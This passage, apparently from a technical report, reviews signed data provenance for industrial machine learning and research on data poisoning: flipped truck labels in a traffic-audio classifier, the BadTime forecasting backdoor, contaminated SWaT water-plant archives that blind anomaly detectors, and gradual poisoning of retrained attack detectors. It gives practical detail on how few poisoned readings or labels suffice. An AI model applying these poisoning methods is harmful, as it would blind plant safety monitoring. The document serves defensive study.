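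The temperatures then have to be joined to motor loads from another system. If someone shifts one system's clock by an hour, the model learns from pairs of values that never occurred together, although each value is genuine. Finally, a technician labels each row "normal" or "failing". The gateway could not have signed those labels, because they did not exist yet.

The plant therefore needs a new signed record at every step, with hashes of the inputs, the code and its settings, and the output.

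| Step | What the record has to cover besides the output | What an attacker could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The signed raw batches, the averaging script, the length of each window | Average only the cooler readings in each window |
| Filter | The resampled file, the rule for dropping rows | Delete the hours before each failure |
| Join | Both source files, the joining script, any clock correction | Pair each temperature with the wrong load |
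| Label | The joined file, the labelling instructions, the person who labelled each row | Change "failing" to "normal" |

Each record names the previous step's output as its input, so an auditor can follow the chain back from the training file to the gateway's roots. However, the hashes alone do not show that the output came from that script and those inputs, because a dishonest data scientist could sign a record that lists the right script and a doctored result. To detect this, the auditor has to rerun the script and compare hashes, which works only if the script gives exactly the same output every time. The auditor cannot rerun a technician's judgement, so checking a label means asking another person to look at the same data.

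### How VAMP signs a data set

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a system designed by Microsoft researchers that signs data sets, training software and finished models. They adapted it, with very few changes, from AMP, a system for authenticating images, video and audio. Project Origin, an alliance of the BBC, CBC, Microsoft and the New York Times against faked media, also uses AMP.

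VAMP's main component is the manifest, a small signed file that describes another file. The manifest contains an identifier, the address of the master copy, one or more hashes of the described file's contents and the identifiers of any source files. The manifest for "training.csv" can sit beside it as "training.csv.man", inside the data file or in an online database. A certificate identifies the signer.

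One hash of the whole contents is enough for a small file. With a large file, a single hash means the checker must read the whole file before verifying any of it, and a mismatch doesn't show where the change is. VAMP can instead split the file into chunks of equal length and list a hash for each. A 10-gigabyte export in one-megabyte chunks needs 10,000 hashes, or 320 kilobytes. Several processors can check chunks at the same time, and a single altered reading changes only one chunk's hash.

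Neural networks usually train on small groups of rows called minibatches, and a cautious team may want to check each one as it loads. Rows of text differ in length, so two minibatches of 64 rows can take up different numbers of bytes. VAMP can therefore list the position and length of each minibatch along with its hash. Engineers often try several minibatch sizes before choosing one, and each size needs its own list of hashes.

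A file's creator records where the file came from by signing a manifest that points to the manifests of its sources. Stokes and colleagues call this a transformation manifest. The manifest for an unpacked data set can point to the one for the compressed version, and a model's manifest can point to those of its training data sets. The pointers form a graph with no loops, which a user can trace from a finished model back to the original files.

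Before training, the model's developer checks the signatures on the manifests, then recomputes the hashes of the data, labels and software and compares them with the signed ones. If everything matches, the developer trains the model and signs a manifest for it, which users can then check. These checks can detect some attacks that signing only the data set would not, such as a change to the training script.

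VAMP also records each manifest, or its hash, in a ledger that preserves the order of publication. This is useful because an attacker who can't forge a manifest may still be able to replace the current data set with last year's and its genuine manifest, and all the signatures would be valid. To prevent this, the training script has to name the exact version it expects rather than accept any file with a valid signature.

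In their preprint, Stokes and colleagues assume that every computer's operating system, the software tools, the VAMP service, its database, the ledger and the certificate authorities are all secure. In a plant, that assumption excludes many of the most likely attackers. For example, an intruder on the data scientist's computer can alter the export before the software hashes it, and VAMP will sign the result. Stokes and colleagues accordingly conclude that the system mitigates "one class" of data poisoning, which is more accurate than the claim of prevention in their title. They also report no test against an actual poisoning attack, so the case for VAMP rests on its design.

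### From VAMP to a standard, and to faster checks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records of origin, best known for its use with photographs and video. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites the VAMP paper's division of poisoning into attacks on data, software and models, and much of its method is similar to VAMP's. A data set in a single file gets a record containing its hash, usually stored in a separate "sidecar" file because most data formats have no room for the record. For a data set of many files, a top-level record lists each file as an ingredient. A model's record can list its training data in the same way.

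The guidance also warns that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with the annotations, the division into training and test data, or the order in which the model receives the examples. It therefore recommends a record for each part of the divided data. Training programs normally shuffle the examples with a random number generator, so to record the order, the plant also has to record the generator's starting value.

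C2PA goes too far in suggesting that statistical analysis of the training and test data can prove that they represent the real world. Such analysis can show that the two sets resemble each other, but they would still do so if someone had removed every example of an overheating bearing before the data was split.

These checks take time, and a team in a hurry may skip them. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) moved the work to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the training. Their program hashed models up to 269 times as fast as ordinary software on a central processor, and data sets up to 180 times as fast. The whole job of loading, checking and preparing the data, which matters more to a training team, ran up to 27 times as fast for a set of small images and up to 10 times as fast for a set of texts. With small batches, the checks took 13% of the total time for the images, compared with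 41% on the central processor.

Sentry also had to handle shuffled data. A Merkle root depends on the order of the items, so Sentry instead uses a lattice hash, which hashes each example separately and adds up the results. The sum is the same in any order, and adding or removing an example requires only one addition or subtraction. Sentry keeps a separate running total for each data supplier, and going from one supplier to 128 increased checking time by only 15%.

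Sentry checks a supplier's signature only after all the batches have gone through, so a model may already have trained on altered data when the check fails, and the team then has to discard it. Gan and Ghodsi say that each example's hash covers the raw data, but they don't say whether it includes the label. If it doesn't, someone could change every label in the data set without affecting the total. The totals are also only 64 bytes long, which seems short for this kind of hash, and an attacker who can make small changes to thousands of examples might find a combination that gives the same total. Like VAMP, Sentry assumes that the people and computers doing the signing are secure.

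### Forty-eight trucks relabelled as cars

An experiment with traffic noise by Dahme (2025), chief technology officer and a partner at the venture capital firm Hack VC, shows how much damage a few changed labels can do. The paper, *Poisoned Acoustics*, uses about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles from microphones at road junctions in Melbourne. As in most factory data, the important cases are rare. About 8,100 of the clips are of cars and only about 260 are of trucks.

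Dahme converted each clip into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment, and trained a small neural network to recognise six types of vehicle. The network was right 87.6% of the time. Dahme then changed the labels on 48 truck clips in the training data to "car", left the audio alone and trained again. Over three runs, the poisoned models classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted cases in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. Overall accuracy was still 87.6%.

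In a second version, Dahme also stamped a small white square on the spectrograms of the 48 relabelled trucks to try to plant a backdoor. The model classified 94.87% of trucks as cars whether or not their spectrograms had the square, because the changed labels had already caused the misclassification.

The 48 clips make up 0.5% of the data set, the figure in Dahme's headline result. But only about 182 of the truck clips were in the training data, so the attacker changed the labels on 26% of them. The network-traffic experiment described earlier found that models performed well with 5% of their labels wrong, but it measured general accuracy. Dahme's attack had a large effect with few changed labels because all of them were in one small class.

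Dahme reports a run with 192 truck labels changed, but the training data is said to contain only 182 trucks. Either that count is wrong or the attack changed fewer than 192 labels. The result with 48 changed labels doesn't have this problem, though it comes from a single network design and a very small class.

### Why overall accuracy hardly moves

Overall accuracy is an average of the scores for each class, weighted by how common the class is in the test data:

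```
accuracy = (truck share × truck score) + (share of others × score on others)
```

If an attack affects only trucks, the second term stays the same, and accuracy falls by the truck share multiplied by the drop in the truck score. Trucks make up 2.7% of the clips, so even a model that went from recognising every truck to recognising none would lose only 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. If a fault accounted for one example in a thousand, a model that stopped recognising it would lose at most 0.1 points.

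This limit holds only if the attack does not affect the other classes, although Dahme presents it as holding for any model and any method of attack. A model that also started to mistake cars for trucks could lose far more accuracy. The limit also depends on the mix of vehicles in the test data, regardless of the mix in the training data. In a test set with equal numbers of all six types, trucks would make up a sixth of the clips, and misclassifying them could lower accuracy by almost 17 points. Building such a test set is one of the least expensive precautions a plant can take.

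A plant that retrains the same model every month may well notice a fall smaller than 2.9 points, the paper's rounded estimate for this attack. Dahme argues that 2.9 points is less than the normal variation between training runs, but gives no figure for that variation.

The reported accuracy did not fall, which is odd. If the original model recognised most trucks and the poisoned one missed nearly all of them, accuracy should have dropped by a point or two. Perhaps the poisoned model made up the loss by mistaking fewer cars for trucks. Alternatively, the original model may have been poor at recognising trucks and often mistaken them for buses or trams. Dahme reports that the original model classified almost no trucks as cars, but not how many trucks it classified correctly. A program that always answered "car" would score 84.4% on this data, so an accuracy of 87.6% is weak evidence that the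 model could recognise anything else.

### What the signed data set would have caught

Dahme's proposed defence is a Merkle tree over the whole data set, with a root signed using ML-DSA-65, the quantum-resistant method described earlier. Each clip gets one leaf:

```
leaf = SHA-256(identifier, label, hash of the audio, hash of the spectrogram)
```

A change to the label, the recording or the spectrogram changes the root. Putting the label in the same leaf as the recording also prevents an attacker from combining genuine parts that don't belong together, such as this month's recordings and last month's labels. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if it doesn't match.

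The program makes this commitment after generating the spectrograms, when the labels have already existed for some time. An attacker who edits the label file before then gets a valid root over 48 false labels. Dahme recommends that each stage of the process sign its output before the next stage uses it, which would move the first signature closer to the labelling. But Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a compromised labelling company and a malicious insider, and either might hold a signing key. The demonstration shows that the program rejects a data set altered after the commitment, which is easier to detect than an earlier change.

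The models' score on trucks would have revealed both attacks immediately, although Dahme concludes that only cryptographic measures defend reliably against both. The reported percentages fit a test set of 39 trucks, of which the poisoned models typically classified 37 as cars. Dahme's table of defences lists scores for each class as a way to detect the changed labels but not the white-square attack, even though that attack also made the model misclassify 95% of ordinary trucks in this experiment. The table also lists hashes of the spectrogram files as a way to detect changed labels, but changing a label does not alter the spectrogram.

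Class scores would miss a narrower attack, for example on one model of truck. They also depend on correct labels in the test data, and an attacker who could relabel the test trucks as well would make the poisoned model look excellent. A plant should therefore check a small test set by hand, sign it, and store it where the people who prepare the training data can't change it. A signature suits a test set because the set changes rarely and has to stay exactly as it was.

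### Signing each label with its data

Some researchers think that signatures make most poisoning a manageable risk. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies would do better to make attacks harder by ordinary means than to follow the advice to build robust models, which resist hostile data by design. These models can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train, and they are usually less accurate.

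They suggest signing each example together with its label to defend against poisoning. Many published attacks assume that the attacker can alter data the company has already collected, and the signature would expose any such change. The attacker would then have to alter the example before anyone labels it, get a job as a labeller, or do both. Altering the example before it is labelled amounts to a clean-label attack, which is harder to carry out. A dishonest labeller has to produce enough wrong labels to affect the model without attracting attention, and companies often send the same example to several labellers. In each case the attacker can affect only new data, so the company can go back to an earlier, trusted version.

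This argument is good when the attacker is an intruder who gets into the archive, but weaker when the attacker already works with the data. The signature on a false label is as valid as any other, and Dahme's result suggests that a dishonest labeller might need only a few dozen false labels. Raff and colleagues put the probability of a poisoning attack at roughly zero, based on their own judgement and a shortage of known cases. Part of their reasoning is that an attacker who has to change a lot of data will find something easier to do, but changing forty-eight labels would take perhaps an hour.

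Having several labellers helps, but it costs more in a factory than in an office. Many people can tell a truck from a car, but there may be only one technician on site who can tell a failing bearing from a noisy one. Spot checks are cheaper. If a second person relabels a random 5% of the clips, the chance of missing all 48 false labels is 0.95^48, or about 9%. On average, the check would find two or three of them. That might not be enough to suggest sabotage, since honest labellers make mistakes too. It would help the plant to check whether the errors all run in the same direction and were signed with the same key.

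A compromised computer can be worse than a dishonest person, because it can sign false labels with an honest technician's key. If an intruder controls the labelling program, the technician can click "failing" and see "failing" on the screen while the program signs "normal". A security chip would not prevent this, just as it does not on a hijacked gateway. The plant could have technicians confirm important labels on a separate device that displays what it is about to sign, which is how some banks confirm large payments. Confirming every row this way would be too much work, but it might be reasonable for the few hundred rows that record failures.

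Returning to an earlier version works only if the plant knows when the attack began. A labeller who slips in one false label a week leaves no obvious point to return to. With signed labels, the plant can at least find everything that person approved and exclude it.

### Which data trained the model?

Suppose a supplier sends a customer a predictive model along with a properly signed data set. The customer can check that nobody has altered the data set, but the signature doesn't prove that the supplier trained the model on it. A VAMP manifest for the model can point to the data, but the supplier signs that manifest too, so the customer still has only the supplier's word that the data was used.

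*Datasig*, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, reduces a data set to a short fingerprint, which was 400 hashes in the company's tests. Two people can compare fingerprints to estimate how much their data sets overlap without showing each other the data. The estimates were within about 5%. If each item included its label, Dahme's 48 changes would probably alter about four of the 400 hashes. A single changed label would leave all 400 the same about nine times in ten, whereas an ordinary hash of the data set would detect it every time. The fingerprint is computed from whatever data set someone gives the tool, so it doesn't prove that a model was trained on that data, although Trail of Bits promotes Datasig as a way to know exactly what data trained a model.

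*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that a dishonest supplier could use to exploit this gap. In its scenario, a company sends clean data and a model design to an outside firm for training. The firm secretly poisons its copy of the data, changes the training procedure and returns a forecasting model with a backdoor. The company's original data set still matches its signature because nobody has changed it.

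The researchers tested this attack on six types of model and seven data sets, including weather measurements and electricity loads. When the trigger was present, the forecast shifted towards a shape the attacker had chosen. In the standard setting, the trigger changed 28 values, spread over two of the input variables. Without the trigger, the average forecasting error was less than 1% higher than that of a model trained on clean data, so an acceptance test would not have revealed the backdoor. The attack still worked when the firm poisoned only 1% of the training examples, and two anomaly detectors were barely better than chance at spotting the trigger. To use the backdoor, the attacker has to get the trigger into the live readings, either by tampering with a few sensors or by changing their data in transit. Signing the data at capture would make it harder to change in transit.

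The backdoor could be removed, but doing so took a lot of clean data. Xiang and colleagues retrained the model briefly on clean data, in some trials after deleting its least active parts. With 5% of the original training data, these methods removed between 18% and 68% of the backdoor's effect. The best method for each data set removed more than 94% only when it had half the original data. Retraining on that much data repeats much of the work the company paid the firm to do.

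The customer needs evidence about the training itself. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a way to produce it. A model learns through a long series of small updates, each based on one batch of data. For every update, the software records a hash of the batch and a fingerprint of the model before and after. It signs these records and links them in a chain so that nobody can later remove or replace one. It then picks about 1% of the updates at random, repeats them from the recorded starting point and checks that the declared data and procedure give the recorded result. The choice depends on records the trainer has already committed to, so the trainer can't follow the declared procedure only for the updates that will be checked.

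These random repeats would miss a single update that used undeclared data 99% of the time. But poisoning usually takes many updates, because the model has to be trained on the false examples repeatedly. If 300 updates used undeclared data, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. In tests, the system detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. A customer can also use the record to check that certain data was not used in training. For example, a plant might want proof that the trainer left out the six weeks of readings from a gateway while an intruder had access to it.

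For a language model with about two billion parameters, the recording made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. These overheads are small, but Liu and Sharma measured them with the training split between two processors, which gave the software idle time for copying. They tested only language models, and a network that learns from vibration data might behave differently.

The method also relies on a program that runs on the trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the trainer can't alter it or forge its behaviour. Cryptographers have broken scrambled programs of this type before, and a hostile training firm would have plenty of time to try. A mathematical proof that the program ran correctly could replace that assumption, but it would take much more computing. If the firm declares poisoned data, every repeated update will still match, so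 the customer has to compare the declared batches with the signed data set, which must itself be free of poisoned data.

Most industrial models are tiny compared with language models, which makes other options practical. Liu and Sharma dismiss full mathematical proofs of training as too slow at large scale, but mention one system that takes just under a second per update for a 10-million-parameter model. Dahme's network is probably smaller. Training it for 20 passes over some 6,700 clips, in batches of 64, takes about 2,100 updates, so the proof might take about half an hour if the proof system can handle that type of network.

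It would be even simpler for the customer to retrain the model. With the signed data, the signed code and the same random starting values, this might take an afternoon on one good computer. The new model may not match the supplier's exactly, because different processors round numbers differently, and comparing their answers on ordinary test data would not reveal a backdoor. But the customer can install the model it has just trained, so it doesn't need to determine whether the supplier's copy can be trusted.

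## Contaminated plant archives: eleven detectors trained on water-treatment data

Many industrial models need no labels on individual readings. An anomaly detector learns normal operation from a plant's archive and raises an alarm when new readings differ from it. Somebody still has to decide which parts of the archive count as normal, and that decision labels millions of readings at once. If those parts include hours when the plant was under attack, the detector learns to treat the attack as normal.

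Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, contaminated the training data of eleven detectors in three ways and measured the damage. The most harmful method used readings taken directly from the plant's own records, which would have passed a notarisation check.

### Eleven days at a test plant

The data comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant in Singapore whose recordings are a standard benchmark for industrial attack detection. Goh, Adepu and colleagues ran the plant for eleven days and recorded 51 sensors, pumps and valves every second (*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, 2017). They ran it without attacks for seven days, then carried out 36 attacks over the last four by changing sensor values on the network before the values reached the controllers. In one attack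 they shut off a pump and held a tank's reported level at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes to make the tank overflow. The level took nearly two hours to settle afterwards.

Ozbek and colleagues used 449,919 readings, each made up of all the values for one second. They dropped seven values that never changed, which left 44 in each reading. About 12% of the readings came from attacks. For most detectors, they divided the readings at random, with 70% for training, 15% for setting the alarm threshold (the validation data) and 15% for testing. The detectors trained only on the roughly 277,000 normal readings in the training data.

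These "normal" readings may not be entirely clean. Ozbek and colleagues say they pooled the files from the quiet days and the attack days, but their totals exactly match those that *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) gives for the attack-day file alone. If the normal readings came from the gaps between attacks, some were recorded while the plant was still recovering.

### Three ways to contaminate the archive

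Ozbek and colleagues set contamination at 1, 3, 5 or 10% of the clean training data. At 1%, that is about 2,770 readings.

Random injection fills the budget with readings picked at random from the attack periods and adds them to the training data as if they were normal. Because the additions enlarge the data set, a 10% budget makes up 9.1% of the total. In a real plant, the same contamination could happen if someone forgot to mark an incident, marked the wrong hours or merged two exports carelessly.

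Similarity-targeted injection adds attack readings that resemble normal ones. The program averages each of the 44 values over all clean readings, measures the straight-line distance from this average to every attack reading, and adds the nearest ones.

The third method, feature noise, alters stored normal readings without adding new ones, as an intruder in the historian might. It adds to each value a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation 0.15 times that of the feature. All values are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program clips any that the noise pushes outside that range.

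### What happened to the detectors

The main measure is F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attack readings that set off an alarm. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either share is low. On this data, a detector that flagged every reading would score about 0.22.

The table gives averages over three runs. The last column is the lowest score in any of the twelve combinations of method and amount.

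| Detector | What it uses to score a new reading | F1, clean training data | Attack readings missed, clean training data | Lowest F1 after contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A neural network's reconstruction of 30 seconds of data | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density around the 20 nearest training readings | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
| Angle-based (ABOD) | Angles to the 10 nearest training readings | 0.87 | 20% | 0.20 |
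| Autoencoder | A neural network's reconstruction of the reading | 0.87 | 20% | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbour (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | A boundary around the training readings | 0.81 | 29% | 0.75 |
| Principal components (PCA) | The main ways in which the values vary together | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
| Histogram (HBOS) | How common each separate value is | 0.77 | 34% | 0.76 |
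| Cluster-based (CBLOF) | Eight clusters of training readings | 0.75 | 39% | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | How few random cuts separate the reading from others | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | Distance from a centre computed without extreme readings | 0.73 | 32% | 0.60 |

At their worst, three of the five best detectors (LOF, ABOD and KNN) scored no better than a detector that always raises the alarm, and each missed more than about 70% of attack readings in at least one condition. Random injection of 1% cut LOF's score from 0.88 to 0.40, KNN's from 0.85 to 0.34 and ABOD's from 0.87 to 0.31. The LSTM autoencoder fell to 0.44 at the same level.

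PCA and the one-class SVM are probably the better choices when a plant's operators suspect that its archive is contaminated. Isolation forest performed no worse when trained on contaminated data, but it missed 42% of attack readings even when trained on clean data.

Similarity-targeted injection usually did less harm than random injection at low levels, but LOF, KNN and ABOD failed as the amount grew. One likely reason is the limited supply of attack readings. At the 10% level, the program had to add about 72% of those available, so it could no longer pick only the ones that looked most normal. Feature noise barely changed any detector's score.

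Ozbek and colleagues set each threshold on clean, correctly labelled readings that included attacks. A plant with the same validation data would have caught the worst failures before installing the detector, because a fall from 0.87 to 0.31 would be obvious. Few plants have such data. If someone has misfiled an attack in the archive, the validation data may well contain the same mistake and hide the damage. The benchmark did not test that case, which is probably more dangerous.

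### Why a few readings can hide an attack

KNN scores a new reading by its distance to the fifth-nearest reading in the training data. An attack reading is normally far from all the training readings. Once the training data contains five similar attack readings, the fifth-nearest is close and KNN raises no alarm, however many normal readings the data also contains. LOF and ABOD also use only a small neighbourhood of readings, so a small group of attack readings can make them miss attacks in the same way.

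The more robust detectors rely on summaries of the whole archive. PCA finds the main patterns in how the 44 values vary together, and these patterns hardly change when 1% of the readings are odd. The histogram method divides each value's range into ten bins, and a nearly empty bin stays nearly empty after a few additions. Isolation forest builds 100 trees, each from 256 randomly chosen readings. At 1% contamination, a tree contains two or three attack readings on average, often from different attacks, so a few random cuts still separate them from the rest.

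Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, found the same pattern in artificial data where the anomalies formed one tight cluster. They measured how often a detector ranks an anomaly as more suspicious than a normal point, where guessing scores 0.5. Isolation forest scored 0.956 and the histogram method 0.947, but LOF scored 0.365 and KNN 0.002, so KNN rated almost every anomaly as more normal than the normal points. But on their other two artificial data sets, the histogram method did worse than guessing while KNN did well. A plant that switches detectors to guard against contamination may therefore stop detecting other faults.

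Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, analysed the case of a single measured value and found that KNN can label clustered anomalies as normal when it checks too few neighbours. Users could increase that number. Isolation forest doesn't need this adjustment, but the gap between the cluster and the normal data has to grow with the square of the number of anomalies, so twice as many anomalies need a gap about four times as wide. Ozbek and colleagues tuned PCA, the SVM and the neural networks but left KNN and LOF at or near their default settings, so their ranking applies to the detectors with those settings.

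The data split probably exaggerates the damage. The injected readings came from the same 36 attacks as the test readings. KNN, LOF and ABOD trained on samples of 50,000 readings, so 1% contamination meant about 500 attack readings, or roughly one for every two minutes of attack. Many test readings therefore had near-copies in the training data. The LSTM autoencoder used a different split, and some of its injected readings seem to have come from its test period. In a real plant, the next attack might look quite different from the misfiled one. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on industrial intrusion detection, points out that nobody repeated any of SWaT's attacks, so the data can't show whether a detector that has learned one attack as normal would miss another of the same kind.

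A deliberate attacker could do better than random injection. To hide one planned attack from KNN, the attacker might need only about thirty similar readings in the archive, enough for five to end up in the sample. PCA is also vulnerable, despite its good results. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied the poisoning of a PCA detector for network traffic in *Antidote* (2009). PCA learns the directions in which the data varies most, so an attacker can add readings that vary strongly in the direction of the planned attack. Ozbek and colleagues did not test attacks optimised against a particular detector, or the gradual poisoning of detectors that keep retraining while the plant runs.

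### Altered records and misfiled records

If the plant had notarised every reading at capture, the check would catch feature noise, because it alters stored values. It would miss the injected attack readings, which are exactly what the historian received at the time, with the right key and date. They were wrongly filed as "normal", and a signature on that label would not reveal the mistake. In this benchmark, the injected attack readings did far more damage than the feature noise.

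That comparison is lopsided because the noise was very weak. If a bearing's temperature normally varies with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the noise would typically move a reading by about 0.6 degrees, whereas the intruder in the earlier example lowered a reading from 71.4 to 61.4. The noise was also random, so it pushed readings in no particular direction. An intruder could overwrite normal readings with copies of attack readings. This would presumably do about as much harm as injection, and notarisation would expose it because the signed records for those seconds contain different values.

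The SWaT attackers changed values on the way to the controllers, so only signatures made inside the sensors would have exposed the false values. Even with those signatures, the overflowing tank and the idle pump would have produced genuine readings of a plant under attack.

### Matching capture times to an incident log

A misfiled reading still carries its true, signed capture time, so nobody can move it to a quiet week unnoticed. If the plant also keeps a log of incidents, the training script can compare the two and leave a reading out when:

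```
incident start − margin  ≤  capture time  ≤  incident end + recovery time
```

Goh and colleagues labelled SWaT in much the same way. They logged the start, end and target of each attack, then used the times to mark the readings by hand. They did not add a recovery time, which a plant would need to do. The attack on the tank lasted 12 minutes, so removing only the readings within the logged times would cut 720 but leave nearly two hours of disturbed readings, up to about 7,200 more. But a very long recovery time could remove every example of the plant recovering, and a detector trained without them may raise false alarms after every ordinary stoppage.

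The gateway supplies the capture time, so an intruder there might set its clock wrong. If the outside authority timestamps one root a minute, its timestamp should be about a minute later than each reading's capture time. If a reading dated 3 p.m. is in a batch stamped at 6.35 p.m., either the clock was wrong or the gateway had lost its connection for several hours. The plant should keep such readings out of training until someone finds out which happened.

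The incident log needs as much protection as the readings, since deleting one line from it would let a whole attack back into the training data. An append-only log, with staff adding corrections as new entries, would work well, though honest mistakes will remain. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that one SWaT attack's start and end times match nothing in the official list of attacks, even though the researchers had carried out the attacks themselves.

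### When nobody noticed the incident

If nobody noticed the attack, the log has no entry for it, and the readings pass both checks. This may be common. In a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, companies had detected only 49% of their industrial incidents within 24 hours, and the survey could not count incidents that nobody found. Dragos' *The Prevention Bias Problem* adds that the plants Dragos investigated struggled to find the data needed to establish what had happened, though Dragos sells monitoring and has an interest in saying so.

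Plants often learn only later when an attack began. Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* describes an attack that caused disruption on 29 December, after which Poland's computer emergency team traced malicious activity back to 18 December. A log written on the day of the disruption would not have included the earlier eleven days of activity. The intruders may not have affected any readings in that time, but a cautious plant would keep those readings out of training until it knew whether they had.

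Notarisation is useful at this point because the plant can correct the log and apply it to old data. If each training set has a signed record of its batches, the team can find every model that used readings from 18 to 29 December and retrain it without them. If the times were unreliable, the team would have to guess which readings to remove or throw out much more of the archive.

Until somebody discovers the incident, the readings are the only evidence of it. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* compared several ways of handling hidden anomalies on four public sets of machine data and found that they can improve detection. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) describes one approach, which is to train several simple detectors on the archive and remove the readings they flag as anomalous before training the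 final detector. A nearest-neighbour filter would probably miss a tight group of attack readings, as KNN did, so isolation forest or histograms seem a better choice.

Any such filter will also flag rare but legitimate events, such as a cleaning cycle or an emergency stop, so an engineer should review the flagged data before anyone deletes it. The filter may flag only a few seconds of an attack. If the engineer recognises the attack and logs the incident, the signed capture times can then identify the rest of the attack data.

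## False readings at the source: a retrained attack detector and a structural monitor

The attack readings in the water-plant benchmark were genuine but wrongly labelled "normal". An attacker who controls a sensor can falsify the readings themselves, without relying on anyone to misfile data. The controller captures the false values, the gateway signs them, and the historian stores them as ordinary operation. Nobody has noticed the attack, so the incident log has no record of it.

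Plants that regularly retrain their detectors are especially exposed. They retrain because normal operation slowly drifts as pumps wear, filters clog and engineers change settings. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite a comparison of two recordings from one test plant, in which this drift made a detector trained on the older recording useless. But if a detector is retrained on last month's readings, anyone who controlled a sensor last month can influence what it treats as normal.

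### What the attacker has to achieve

Suppose an attacker wants to make a tank overflow by reporting that it is nearly empty, so that the controller keeps filling it. The detector would normally raise an alarm, because the reported level doesn't fit the flow into the tank. The attacker therefore starts reporting slightly wrong levels long before the attack. Each retraining on these readings shifts what the detector accepts, until it accepts the planned attack.

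Kravchik and colleagues tested this on autoencoders, neural networks that compress a short window of readings and then try to reconstruct it. A network trained on normal data reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The alarm rule is roughly:

```
error at one moment = largest gap between measured and reconstructed value, over all signals
alarm if the smallest error in the window > threshold
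```

Because the rule uses the smallest error, a brief spike doesn't set off the alarm. The researchers scaled each signal so that its normal range had a width of 1, and usually set the threshold at 0.2. For a tank whose level normally varies by 300 millimetres, that threshold would be an error of 60 millimetres.

The attacker needs the retrained detector to accept the planned attack. The detector must also accept every false reading sent along the way, because the plant trains only on data that raised no alarm. And it must not start raising alarms about genuine readings, or engineers would investigate.

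The controller makes this harder for the attacker because it acts on the same false values that the detector receives, and the other sensors then measure the plant's response. In several earlier studies, the attacker could send one value to the controller and a different one to the detector, which gives the attacker much more freedom.

In another respect the experiments favour the attacker, who knows everything about the detector, including its internal numbers and retraining schedule. Kravchik and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that states are often behind attacks on industrial systems. A state might well steal a copy of a detector, but most intruders would have to guess some of these details.

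### Hard to poison in 2020, easier in 2021

The three main papers on this attack reach different conclusions. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found detectors hard to poison. The 2021 paper reported that most of its attacks succeeded. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to a simulated chemical plant.

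| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks to hide | Ten recorded SWaT attacks, weakened | Seven SWaT attacks on tank levels, re-created in normal data | Four new attacks on a simulated chemical plant |
| Signals the detector used | Two, then four for some attacks | Three or four | Three or four |
| Outcome | Four weakened attacks hidden, none after changes to the detector | Six of seven hidden at every window length with the simpler method | All four hidden until just before the plant shut down |

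In 2020, the detector used the attacked sensor and one related signal, such as the flow into the same tank. Kravchik and Shabtai couldn't hide any of the ten attacks at full strength, so they weakened the attacks. Four then passed, although one needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold. Adding two related signals to the detector blocked three of the four, and halving the threshold blocked the fourth. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated".

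The 2021 experiments used two methods to choose the false readings. The first moved in steps from normal values towards the planned attack, and the second calculated how each change to the training data would alter the trained network. The first method hid six of the seven attacks with detector windows of 2, 10, 20 and 30 readings. It needed between 1 and 39 poisoned stretches of data, each at least one full cycle of the signal. It hid the seventh attack only with the shortest window. The second method hid four of the seven attacks at every window length.

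Two of the attacks, both of which falsified the level of SWaT's first tank, allow a close comparison between the papers. In 2020, a detector with four signals, a threshold of 0.2 and a window of two readings resisted poisoning for both attacks, but in 2021 a detector with the same signals, threshold and window length accepted both after one or two poisoned stretches. The extra sensors therefore can't explain the first detector's resistance.

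Kravchik and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but a change in the attacks probably accounts for much of it. The 2020 paper used the values recorded during SWaT's attacks, many of which were far outside the range of the training data. One false water level reached 1.814 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. The 2021 paper applied similar changes to normal data instead, because the true levels during the recorded attacks were unknown. The false value then differed from the true one by at most the width of the normal range. Experiments with artificial waves in 2020 had already shown that a false peak above the normal maximum was much harder to hide than a false value inside the normal range.

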